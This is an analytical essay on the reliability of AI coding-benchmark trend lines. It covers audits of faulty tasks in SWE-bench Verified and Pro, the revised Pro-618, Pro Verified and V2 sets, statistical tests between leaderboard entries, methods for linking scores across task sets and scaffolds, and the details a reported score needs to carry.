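In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues published an estimate in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, examine each task's instructions and tests, along with other agents' recorded attempts. It marked a fault as major if experienced developers could hardly tell from the instructions what the tests would accept, and as minor if they could work it out with some effort, though a few would probably choose another reasonable reading and fail.

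They then recalculated the public leaderboard without the faulty tasks. These are four of the top entries:

| Leaderboard entry | All tasks (%) | Without major faults (%) | Without major or minor faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 90.8 |
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 83.6 | 90.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 87.8 |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8 | 80.0 | 88.0 |

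The leader's score rose from 79.2% by about 5 points with the lenient filter and nearly 12 with the strict one. Even if the leader had failed every removed task, the lenient filter must have removed at least 29 tasks and the strict one at least 64.

The 5-point figure is the more reliable of the two. When people checked 25 of the major faults found in Verified, they fully agreed with 92%. They fully agreed with only 63% of a sample of minor faults that the agent had found in 12 benchmarks without seeing recorded attempts.

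An auditor who sees an agent fail may look for faults in the task to explain the failure, and removing failed tasks always raises a score. Wang and colleagues found that their auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, but the auditor could still have been somewhat more suspicious of tasks with failed attempts.

For a trend line, it matters more whether all systems gain equally. Under the lenient filter, each of the top 15 entries gained between 4.1 and 5.3 points, so rescoring them all would barely change the comparison. Under the strict filter, the gains ranged from 10.7 to 13.2 points, and some entries moved up or down eight places. Plotting one filtered score among unfiltered ones would distort the trend far more, since even the smallest strict gain exceeds the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9% that OpenAI described as a slowdown.

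### From Verified to Pro

The public set of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. For each task, people wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces.

Verified and Pro also contain different kinds of tasks. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the tasks in both benchmarks. Bug fixes make up 87.0% of Verified but 47.3% of Pro. In Verified, 86.2% of the changes stay within one file, while 59.2% of those in Pro affect several modules.

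Scores were lower on Pro than on Verified. Anthropic reported 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Verified and 53.4% on Pro, a difference of 28 points. Outside evaluators running the same model in bare scaffolds got 78.2% and 56.7%, a difference of about 22 points. A chart that switched from Verified to Pro in early 2026 would therefore show a sharp drop even though the model had not changed.

Pro scores then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). OpenAI does not name the models or scaffolds behind the two scores, so some of the gain may come from better scaffolds.

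### The July audit

OpenAI used an automated filter that flagged 286 of Pro's tasks as suspicious, then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken on their verdicts, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

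Many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro were the same as in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify one space and the hidden test requires two. Other tests accepted incomplete fixes.

Systems can pass some of the broken tasks. If every broken task rejected every patch, no system could score much above 70%, but the best score was already 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the best system must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

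Weak tests explain some of these passes, but not all. The agents found weak tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, and the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4%, about 69. Weak tests therefore can't explain at least 26 of the passes by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers'. In those tasks, the system presumably guessed a requirement that the instructions left out or had already been exposed to the original fix. A score on Pro therefore includes both undeserved failures and undeserved passes, in proportions that can differ between models.

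### Three revised versions

Researchers dealt with the faults in different ways, which left several benchmarks with nearly the same name:

| Version | Tasks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | – |
| Pro-618 | 618 | 113 tasks removed, none repaired |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | Not given here | 102 tasks refined |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 391 tasks repaired, 89 discarded, new grader |

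Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba made Pro-618 for their own training experiments. They removed a task only if someone had published evidence of a fault in it. That evidence came from a public audit by June Kim for 112 of the 113 removed tasks, and from OpenAI's audit for the other one. The subset therefore probably still contains many of the tasks OpenAI considers broken.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a September 2026 paper, started from public complaints and earlier audits and tested its repairs by running models on them. Pro Verified and V2 also restrict agents' access to outside solutions, which can lower scores sharply. In Pro Verified's tests, one model lost 186 passes and gained 15.

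V2 is the most extensive revision. Scale AI, the company behind Pro, produced it with Reflection AI. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work. The rewritten instructions had to mention every behaviour the hidden tests checked, without explaining how the human fix achieved it. The engineers did not loosen tests to match the instructions. After each rewrite, an engineer who had seen neither the old instructions nor the human fix wrote a solution from the new text, and the team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed.

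One repaired task comes from vuls, a tool that scans computers for security flaws. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires the folder name without its ending ("Sample" for "Sample.app"), a rule the old instructions left out. No system in the team's earlier runs had solved the task. After the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems they tried solved it.

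Other repairs changed the grades of patches that were already correct. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct patch also has to update a sample configuration file. The hidden tests change the same file, and the old grader could not apply them on top of the agent's edit. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together lost 44 runs to this problem across the benchmark. The new grader restores such files before it adds the tests.

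The V2 team repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66% of Pro, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 30%. For 228 of these tasks, the repair concerned only the grading setup or facts about the environment, and another 21 fall into a miscellaneous category that includes harmless rewording. The other 231 make up 32% of Pro, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two audits used different categories and may not have picked the same tasks.

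### The same models before and after the repairs

Zhao and colleagues ran several models on both Pro and V2. Two are Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models, and the others are versions that the team trained further. Each score is an average of three rounds.

| Model | Pro, 731 tasks (%) | Pro-618 (%) | V2, 642 tasks (%) | Rise from Pro to V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.9 | 52.6 | 81.6 | 28.7 |
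| The same, trained on one mixed pool of tasks | 52.7 | 55.5 | 81.6 | 28.9 |
| The same, trained with the team's full method | 56.4 | 58.0 | 86.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 48.8 | – | 73.3 | 24.6 |
| The same, trained with the team's full method | 51.1 | – | 77.0 | 25.9 |

The rise of 25 to 30 points is about as large as Claude Opus 4.6's drop from Verified to Pro. A chart that switched from Verified to Pro and then to V2 could therefore show a large drop followed by a similar rise, even if the models' abilities had not changed.

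Discarding 89 tasks explains only a small part of the rise. Qwen3.6-27B solved about 387 of the original 731 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 642 tasks kept, its score would have risen only 7.3 points, to 60.3%. The other 21 points or more must come from the repaired tasks, the new grader or differences in how the team ran the tests.

Zhao and colleagues used SWE-agent for Pro and mini-SWE-agent for V2, with different time limits, and they warn that the scores are not directly interchangeable. In V2's three-scaffold experiment, the largest spread for any model was 7.5 points. If the change of scaffold helped Qwen by that much, the repairs would still account for about 14 points. The repairs are probably the main cause of the increase, but these runs are not enough to calculate their exact effect.

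Qwen3.6-27B scored slightly lower on Pro-618 than on the full set, even though removing 113 faulty tasks should have raised its score. If nothing else had changed, the model would have solved about 62 of the removed tasks (55%), which is no worse than its usual rate. But the team used a third scaffold for Pro-618, which could have hidden a real gain.

The choice of version affects whether a training method seems to work. Training on the mixed pool raised Qwen3.6-27B's score by 2.9 points on Pro-618, but lowered it by 0.3 on Pro and left it unchanged on V2. The researchers had used Pro-618 to choose which stage of the training run to keep, which partly explains the higher score there. Their full method did better on all three, by 3.5 points on Pro, 4.6 on V2 and 5.4 on Pro-618.

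### V2 is already close to its ceiling

The V2 team ran the leading systems of late 2026 on the repaired tasks. It also reported scores on the Hard split, its set of 51 difficult tasks.

| System | V2 (%) | Tasks failed, out of 642 | Hard split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 99.4 | 4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 99.1 | 6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 96.9 | 20 | 90.2 |
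| Gemini 3.8 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 94.9 | 33 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 87.2 | 82 | 52.9 |

Each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. Opus 5 failed only four, which leaves almost no room to measure the next model's progress. The repaired successor to Verified is easier for Opus 5 than Verified itself, on which Vals AI measured its score at 97%.

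The Hard split still distinguishes some systems. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score about the same on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the 51 hard tasks and Gemini solves 30. The split does not distinguish the top four systems from one another, and each task is worth about two percentage points.

The repairs may also favour the models that were used to find the faults. Part of the V2 audit relied on runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and flagged tasks in which the grader had rejected a reasonable patch from one of them. A model that writes different kinds of patches could have run into faults that the audit missed. The effect is probably small, because this part of the audit flagged only 39 tasks that the other part had missed. GPT-5.6 also finished behind Kimi K3, which was not used in the audit.

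### Is a repair worth the break in the series?

Faulty tasks distort a trend even when nobody changes the benchmark. Suppose a share *f* of the tasks reject every patch. A system that solves a share *T* of the sound tasks then gets a score of

$$S=(1-f)\,T$$

If the faulty share *f* is 30%, a real gain of 10 points appears as 7, and the line levels off at 70% as if models had stopped improving. In practice, models pass some of the faulty tasks, so the plateau is less sharp, but the last part of the curve depends on lucky guesses and remembered fixes. Leaving the faulty tasks unchanged keeps the series consistent but makes it a worse measure of programming.

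The V2 team argues that a clean benchmark is useful even when top scores are near the maximum. Smaller and cheaper models still differ by ten points or more, and comparisons of cost and speed mean little if some tasks are impossible. A company can also use the tasks to check for faults in its own product, because a failure on a task that every recent system solves deserves investigation.

Scores on Pro and V2 do not belong in the same series. The repairs also change what the test measures. The engineers added a missing requirement to 119 tasks, often an exact value or wording, so V2 tests how well an agent follows complete instructions. Bug reports in real projects are rarely that complete, and developers often settle the details in long discussions. The fuller instructions are fairer to an agent that has nobody to ask, but a score of 99.4% on V2 does not mean that it could handle 99.4% of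 the original requests.

Repairing the tasks seems right for anyone who needs to know what a current model can do. Repairs damage the series, but the damage is manageable if the maintainers give each revision its own version number and publish all the grades, as the V2 team recommends. Unannounced repairs would be much worse, since readers could mistake a 29-point correction for progress in the models.

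### What developers and evaluators report now

No single version has replaced Verified. Wang and colleagues collected the benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five major model announcements from March and April 2026, and Verified was still among them even though OpenAI had already abandoned it. Anthropic reported a Verified score for Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Vals AI published one for Claude Opus 5 in September. The V2 scores for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from the benchmark's makers, who ran the models themselves. Zhao and colleagues report scores on Pro, Pro-618 and V2 side by side, which is more informative than choosing one.

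Other evaluators have stopped using SWE-bench variants. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in its Coding Agent Index with Datacurve's DeepSWE test. The Decoder reports that the switch raised the index score of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, moving it past Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro in that index, although CAIS had measured 54.7% for Codex with the older GPT-5.4. The two evaluators probably used different tasks or settings.

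OpenAI has not recommended another benchmark in Pro's place. It wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of adapting code changes people made for other reasons. It is unclear whether many model developers will adopt V2 for their announcements, since their best models already solve nearly all of it.

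## How can a comparable series be rebuilt?

The most direct method is to rerun old and new models in one fixed setup. This costs money, and outsiders cannot rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. Three cheaper methods use existing results. An analyst can rescore systems on the tasks they share, link two task sets through systems tested on both, or fit one statistical model to all the results.

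### Rescoring on shared tasks

If two systems have task-by-task results, an analyst can drop every task that only one of them attempted and recompute both scores. SWE-bench's maintainers publish such results for leaderboard submissions, and Liu and colleagues found 254 usable sets. Developers' announcements usually give only a total.

Vals AI publishes the share of tasks each model solved in each band of estimated working time. These shares can be used to rescore those models on the 45 Verified tasks estimated to take more than an hour, which are almost certainly the same 45 that Anthropic used as its hard subset. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 50% (21) of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band and one of the three longer tasks, for a total of 22 out of 45. All the runs below used mini-SWE-agent.

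| Model | All 500 tasks (%) | Long tasks solved, out of 45 | Score on long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 13 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4 | 17 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4 | 22 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 19 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 29 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 33 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 41 | 91.1 |

Anthropic reported an average of 21.7 tasks for Sonnet 4.6, nearly the same as the 22 here, but 20.4 for Sonnet 4.5, against 13 in the table. Chance variation in a single run has a standard deviation of at most 3.3 tasks at that level, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Anthropic had given the model more tools and better prompts. The gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 is therefore 1.3 tasks in Anthropic's setup and 9 in the table's, on the same tasks. Rescoring makes the task lists match, but it can't correct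 for a different scaffold or number of attempts.

Comparing scores on only the shared tasks also fails when the lists share few tasks. Lite and Verified have 93 tasks in common, and a score of 50% on 93 tasks has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points.

### Can a one-point step mean anything?

Shared results also allow a paired test of whether one system beat another by more than chance would explain. Liu and colleagues used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed. If the two systems are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one.

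A paired test of neighbouring entries in the top thirty on Verified showed no significant difference at the 5% level for any of the 29 pairs. The median gap between neighbours was one task, while the median number of tasks on which they disagreed was 61. With 61 disagreements, the gap would have to be about $1.96\sqrt{61}$, or 15 tasks (3 percentage points), to be significant at that level.

A one-point step on Verified's 500 tasks is five tasks. Even in the best case, where the newer system solves everything the older one did and five tasks more, the step can't pass this test, because five fair coin flips would all land the same way with probability $2\times(1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. The smallest step that can pass is six tasks, and only if the newer system also solves everything the older one did.

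On the full set, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The 24 entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a median gap of 42 tasks, or 1.8 points. The full set has more than four times as many tasks as Verified, so the test can detect smaller percentage-point differences, but the main reason is probably that the entries are further apart. The top thirty on Verified are all within 8.8 points.

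A new record that beats the old one by a point is therefore weak evidence of a better system. The overall trend can still be reliable, because small steps can add up to a large one. Among the 435 pairs in the Verified top thirty, 194 differed significantly, or 41 after a correction for running so many tests. A pair without a significant difference isn't proven equal. A chart would be easier to read correctly if it grouped entries that the tests can't separate. Liu and colleagues get three groups in the top thirty, or two with the stricter correction.

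Dropping the uninformative tasks does not make neighbouring entries easier to separate. The top twenty entries all solved the same 250 tasks and all failed the same 41, leaving 209 that distinguish them. On those 209, the leader's score falls from 79.2% to 69.9% and the twentieth entry's from 72.4% to 53.6%. The gap grows from 6.8 points to 16.3, but it is still a difference of 34 tasks. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty this way, the test still separated no neighbours. They estimate that separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

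### Linking through systems that took both tests

When two task sets share few or no tasks, an analyst has to link them through systems that were tested on both with the same or a similar scaffold.

Several models have scores on both Verified and the original SWE-bench Pro. CAIS ran them on Pro in Terminus-2, and Vals AI ran them on Verified in mini-SWE-agent. Both scaffolds give the model only a command line. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 56.7% on Pro and 78.2% on Verified. To check the method, its Verified score can be estimated from its Pro score, using each GPT-5.4 model's scores on the two benchmarks in turn, and compared with the actual 78.2%.

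The simplest way to convert a model's score from one set to the other is to add the gap between the linking model's scores on the two sets. The other way is to multiply the model's odds of success by the ratio of the linking model's odds on the two sets. GPT-5.4, the linking model, has odds of 1.02 on Pro and 3.59 on Verified, a ratio of 3.5. Opus 4.6 has odds of 1.31 on Pro, and multiplying by 3.5 gives 4.6, or an estimated Verified score of 82.2%.

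| Linking model | Pro (%) | Verified (%) | Gap (points) | Estimate for Opus 4.6 from the gap (%) | Estimate from odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 78.2 | 27.7 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 73.0 | 34.7 | 91.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 89.1 | 83.5 |

Every estimate is too high. Using odds reduces the error from 6–13 points to 4–7 and makes the choice of linking model matter less. Sampling error could produce a miss of two or three points, so it might explain most of the error in GPT-5.4's estimate, but probably not in the mini model's. The actual gap between Opus 4.6's Verified and Pro scores is 21.5 points, which suggests a much smaller difference in difficulty between the two than any of OpenAI's models do.

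Changing the scaffold on one side of the comparison changes the estimate as much as changing the model does. Using GPT-5.4 mini's 50.7% on Pro in Codex, the odds method gives 77.5% for Opus 4.6, which is closer to the actual score than any estimate in the table. This is a coincidence, because the calculation now combines the change of task set with a change of scaffold, which offsets the error.

A link should therefore use several systems from different developers, some scoring above the score to be converted and some below, and report how much the resulting estimates vary. For Verified and Pro, they vary enough to hide a year's progress in some of the series from earlier sections.

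### Running old and new models in one scaffold

Epoch AI's Verified series shows what re-running involves. Its scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. The model has a command line and two file-editing tools, one modelled on Anthropic's editor and one on OpenAI's patch tool. Epoch AI chose these two editing tools because they belong to the two leading programming interfaces and have changed little over several generations of models.

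Each model attempts the 484 tasks that run reliably on Epoch AI's machines. It can use up to 2 million uncached tokens, including its reasoning, and 20 million tokens read from a cache. Once it passes either limit, it must submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI reports that models hit these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

The February 2026 upgrade, version 2.0.0, raised scores significantly. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and now shows only results from the new version by default. Keeping the old scores in the series would have made every model tested after the upgrade look better than it was relative to those tested before.

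The rebuilt series is shorter because models that nobody re-ran no longer appear in the default view. Epoch AI also changed the scaffold, environments and token limits at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise in scores. The changes since then have been small. Three updates by early March added Claude Code and Codex as optional scaffolds and fixed a token-counting bug for Google's models, among other things. Epoch AI expected none of them to affect existing scores.

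METR's March 2026 study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written changes still used Epoch AI's runs from before the upgrade. METR noted that those scores tend to be lower than the developers' own, and guessed that this affects the automated and human verdicts about equally. That assumption is reasonable for measuring the gap between the two verdicts, but plotting the study's scores beside version 2 results will create a false jump.

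The obvious way to measure such a jump is to compare the old and new scores of models that have both. Epoch AI's description of the upgrade gives no such pairs, but SWE-bench's bash-only track has one. According to Tabbit's copy of that leaderboard, GPT-5.2 at high effort scored 71.8% with version 1.17.2 of mini-SWE-agent and 72.8% with version 2.0.0. The difference is five tasks, too few to show that the new version helps at all. One model's scores also can't establish that the two versions are comparable, which SWE-bench warns against assuming. The new version may raise scores far more for a model that handled the old command format badly.

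Vals AI's results form the longest series in one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5, the score in this series rose 27 points, from 70% to 97%, while the headline score rose 15 points, from a selected 82% to 97%. However, Vals AI doesn't list a version number for the scaffold and no longer runs Verified on new models.

At the prices Vals AI lists, running all 500 tasks cost a moderate amount, about $135 for GPT-5 and $525 for Claude Opus 4.5. Using fewer tasks saves money, but scores can then vary widely between runs. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton that tests models on a random 50 tasks, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68%, a difference as large as the one between second and fourth place.

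Re-running models has limits even with the full set. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the company hosting an open model can change its score through errors, cut-off responses or a lost setting. One host never received the requested reasoning effort for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so all three effort levels performed the same. Such faults affect new models most, which would make the latest scores in a series too low. Memorised answers have the opposite effect. OpenAI considers Verified increasingly contaminated, and a newer model that has seen more of the answers keeps that advantage in any scaffold.

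### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Exam boards have long had to compare students who sat different exams. They use item-response models, which put student ability and question difficulty on the same scale, so a student who got 60% on a hard exam can rank above one who got 70% on an easy exam.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted this to coding agents by splitting ability into two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold. The probability that model *m* in scaffold *s* solves task *j* is

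$$p=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$ are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. If the two abilities add up to the task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The estimates are the values that best fit all the recorded passes and failures. Separating the two abilities is useful because two leaderboards often include the same model but seldom with the same scaffold.

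Ge and colleagues fitted the model jointly to Verified, Pro and two other coding benchmarks. The average difficulty was −0.867 for Verified and 0.407 for Pro. The difference of 1.27 means the odds of solving an average task are about 3.6 times higher on Verified. This is similar to the factors of 2.7 to 4.4 from the individual links, though the quantities aren't quite the same because a whole score averages over easy and hard tasks. The fit also left out tasks that no system solved.

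The estimates can also divide a trend between models and scaffolds:

| | Claude 2 with retrieval | Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −2.86 | 2.61 | 5.47 |
| Scaffold | −2.95 | −0.46 | 2.49 |
| Total | −5.81 | 2.14 | 7.96 |

By this account, the scaffold contributed 31% of the rise and the model 69%. A much cruder comparison gave a similar estimate, a quarter, for the scaffold's share of Stanford's two-point trend line.

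The division assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, and the reversals that Liu and colleagues found show that this is sometimes badly wrong. Ge and colleagues tested the fit by predicting results for pairings of model and scaffold that were left out of the fitting. On Verified, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a simple baseline. This is a good result, but a fit can do well on this test mostly by telling easy tasks from hard ones, and still make large errors for particular pairings.

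The estimate for the smaller gpt-oss-20b is probably one of those errors. Its fitted ability is −4.0, below Claude 2, although Mavrin got 60.4% on Verified from it with the tools it expected. The equation has no term for a model that cannot use its scaffold's tools, so those failures lower the model's ability estimate. Scaffold estimates are also unreliable because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, and the fit can attribute a model's strength to a scaffold that was used with no other model.

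A new benchmark still needs some results of its own. When Ge and colleagues withheld the Pro results and predicted them from the task text and the other benchmarks, their best version ranked a success above a failure 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a fit that included Pro. Ability estimates are also least precise for the strongest systems. In Liu and colleagues' item-response fit to Verified, the standard error was about 50% larger for the top ten than for a median system, because so many tasks are now too easy to tell the leaders apart.

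Item-response models can reduce the number of tasks that need re-running. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) choose the most informative 10% of a benchmark's tasks, run a new system only on those and estimate its full score. They train the method on records of how earlier systems worked through each task. The average error was 4.1 points over Lite, Verified, Pro and the full set. That is accurate enough to place an old model roughly on a chart, but not to rank models with similar scores. Complete records were available for 70 systems on Verified and 35 on Lite, but only 14 each on Pro and the full set.

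Where only total scores exist, an analyst can treat each benchmark as a single item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, many of them outside programming. SWE-bench Verified was one of the poorer fits. Its predicted scores were too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because Anthropic trains its models more heavily for code. A single scale for general ability is therefore a poor way to fill gaps in a coding series, especially one that includes models from different developers.

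### What a score needs to carry with it

All four methods would be easier if each score came with six facts:

| Fact | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Task list and version | GPT-4o: 16% on the full set, 33.2% on Verified |
| Excluded tasks | GPT-5: 74.9% on 477 tasks, between 71.5% and 76.1% on all 500 |
| Number of attempts and selection rule | Claude Sonnet 4: 72.7% with single attempts, 80.2% with selection |
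| Scaffold and its version | o3-mini: 39% in Agentless, 61% with OpenAI's tools |
| Effort setting | GPT-5.2 in one scaffold: 71.8% at high effort, 69.0% with none listed |
| Number of runs averaged | Ten runs of one agent: best and worst 2.2 to 6.0 points apart |

The date of the run also belongs there for models accessed through a company's interface, because the company can change the model without changing its name.

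Audits suggest that much of this is missing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks on five kinds of disclosure, from 0 for absent to 1 for complete. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or short coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the test environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change. Several gave only a version tag, which someone can later attach to different software.

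In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, the original SWE-bench paper got half marks for identifying the benchmark, because it gives the number of tasks but no version of the dataset or grader, and zero for its scaffold. The zero seems harsh for a paper that tested models with a single prompt, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor might have marked the item as not applicable. One person did all the scoring. The audit also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about the announcements that supply the data for most trend lines.

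Liu and colleagues found a single usable model tag on only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions (46%) on the leaderboard. Even the usable tags were inconsistent, with both "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet" used for the same model. Liu and colleagues also had to infer the scaffold from each submission's name. Some of the other 73 submissions may combine several models, which no single tag could describe. On SWE-bench's multimodal set, 10 of 22 submissions recorded how many tasks were solved but not which ones, so those 10 cannot be rescored or used in paired tests.

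Liu and colleagues propose a structured record of the model, scaffold, version and number of attempts, with a note of any change to the grading software. These details can be impossible to reconstruct a year later, but developers already know them when they submit a result, so recording them then would take almost no effort.
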